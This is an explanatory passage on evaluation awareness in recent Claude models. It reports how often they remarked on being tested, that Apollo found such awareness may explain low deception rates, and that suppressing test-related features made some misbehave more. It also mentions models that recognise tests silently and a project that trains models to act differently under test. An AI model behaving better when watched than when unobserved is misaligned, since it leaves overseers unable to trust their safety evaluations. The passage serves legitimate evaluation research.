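Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports tests of that model, gives evidence of this difficulty. An automated auditor put the model through many scenarios, and in about 13% of the transcripts the model refused or remarked that something looked like a test. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, the model mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. In tests by the nonprofit Apollo Research, it did so unambiguously 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo also found that,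 in at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Sonnet 4.5 talks about being tested more often than earlier models did, but it may not be better at detecting tests. When the institute asked it outright to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as those models. They may have recognized tests just as often without mentioning it, in which case their results are suspect too. Anthropic believes that Sonnet 4.5's remarks are related to safety training on situations broadly similar to the tests. If so, the benefits of such training spread poorly to other situations, and it may also teach the model what a test looks like.

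The next models also recognized tests. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model so often recognized them as tests, according to a system card passage that the blogger Willison quotes. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* includes evaluation awareness as a regular part of the alignment assessment. Written translations of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity later revealed cases in which the model recognized a test without saying so.

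One way to correct for this is to make scenarios more realistic. Anthropic filtered out some of the auditor's least plausible scenarios, and without the filter Sonnet 4.5's scores for test awareness were about 25% higher. Another way is to compare tests with real use. Anthropic monitored a sample of roughly 10% of the model's actions in its staff's everyday coding and found no rise in worrying behaviour. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model also improved in tests that look exactly like ordinary use, so recognising tests is probably not the main reason for its better scores. This is good evidence about common situations, but a model seldom has the chance to do something disastrous during ordinary coding.

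Researchers can also try to reduce a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's team found features linked to tests and suppressed them while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked through the test scenarios. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Recognizing the tests had therefore improved some of its results but did not explain all of its progress over those models.

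The results of steering can also be ambiguous. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, reports that the features that grew during training included ones for suspicious content, fiction and AI safety. Suppressing them could make a model more gullible or less concerned with safety, so it might misbehave more even if it had never recognized the test. Deleting the model's visible remarks about tests from its reasoning, by contrast, may change too little, since the model may still recognize the test without saying so.

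Chen and colleagues used a simpler safeguard in their later experiments, in which agents trained larger models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any method that made the model significantly more aware of tests than it had been before training. Anyone proposing a fix for a learned goal could report the same before-and-after comparison, although it will miss cases where the model recognizes a test without showing it in what it writes.

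To find out whether such corrections work, researchers need models whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua describes a project that deliberately trains models to act differently in tests. If steering or a more realistic scenario brings out the hidden behaviour in those models, researchers have more reason to trust that technique on a model whose goals are unknown.
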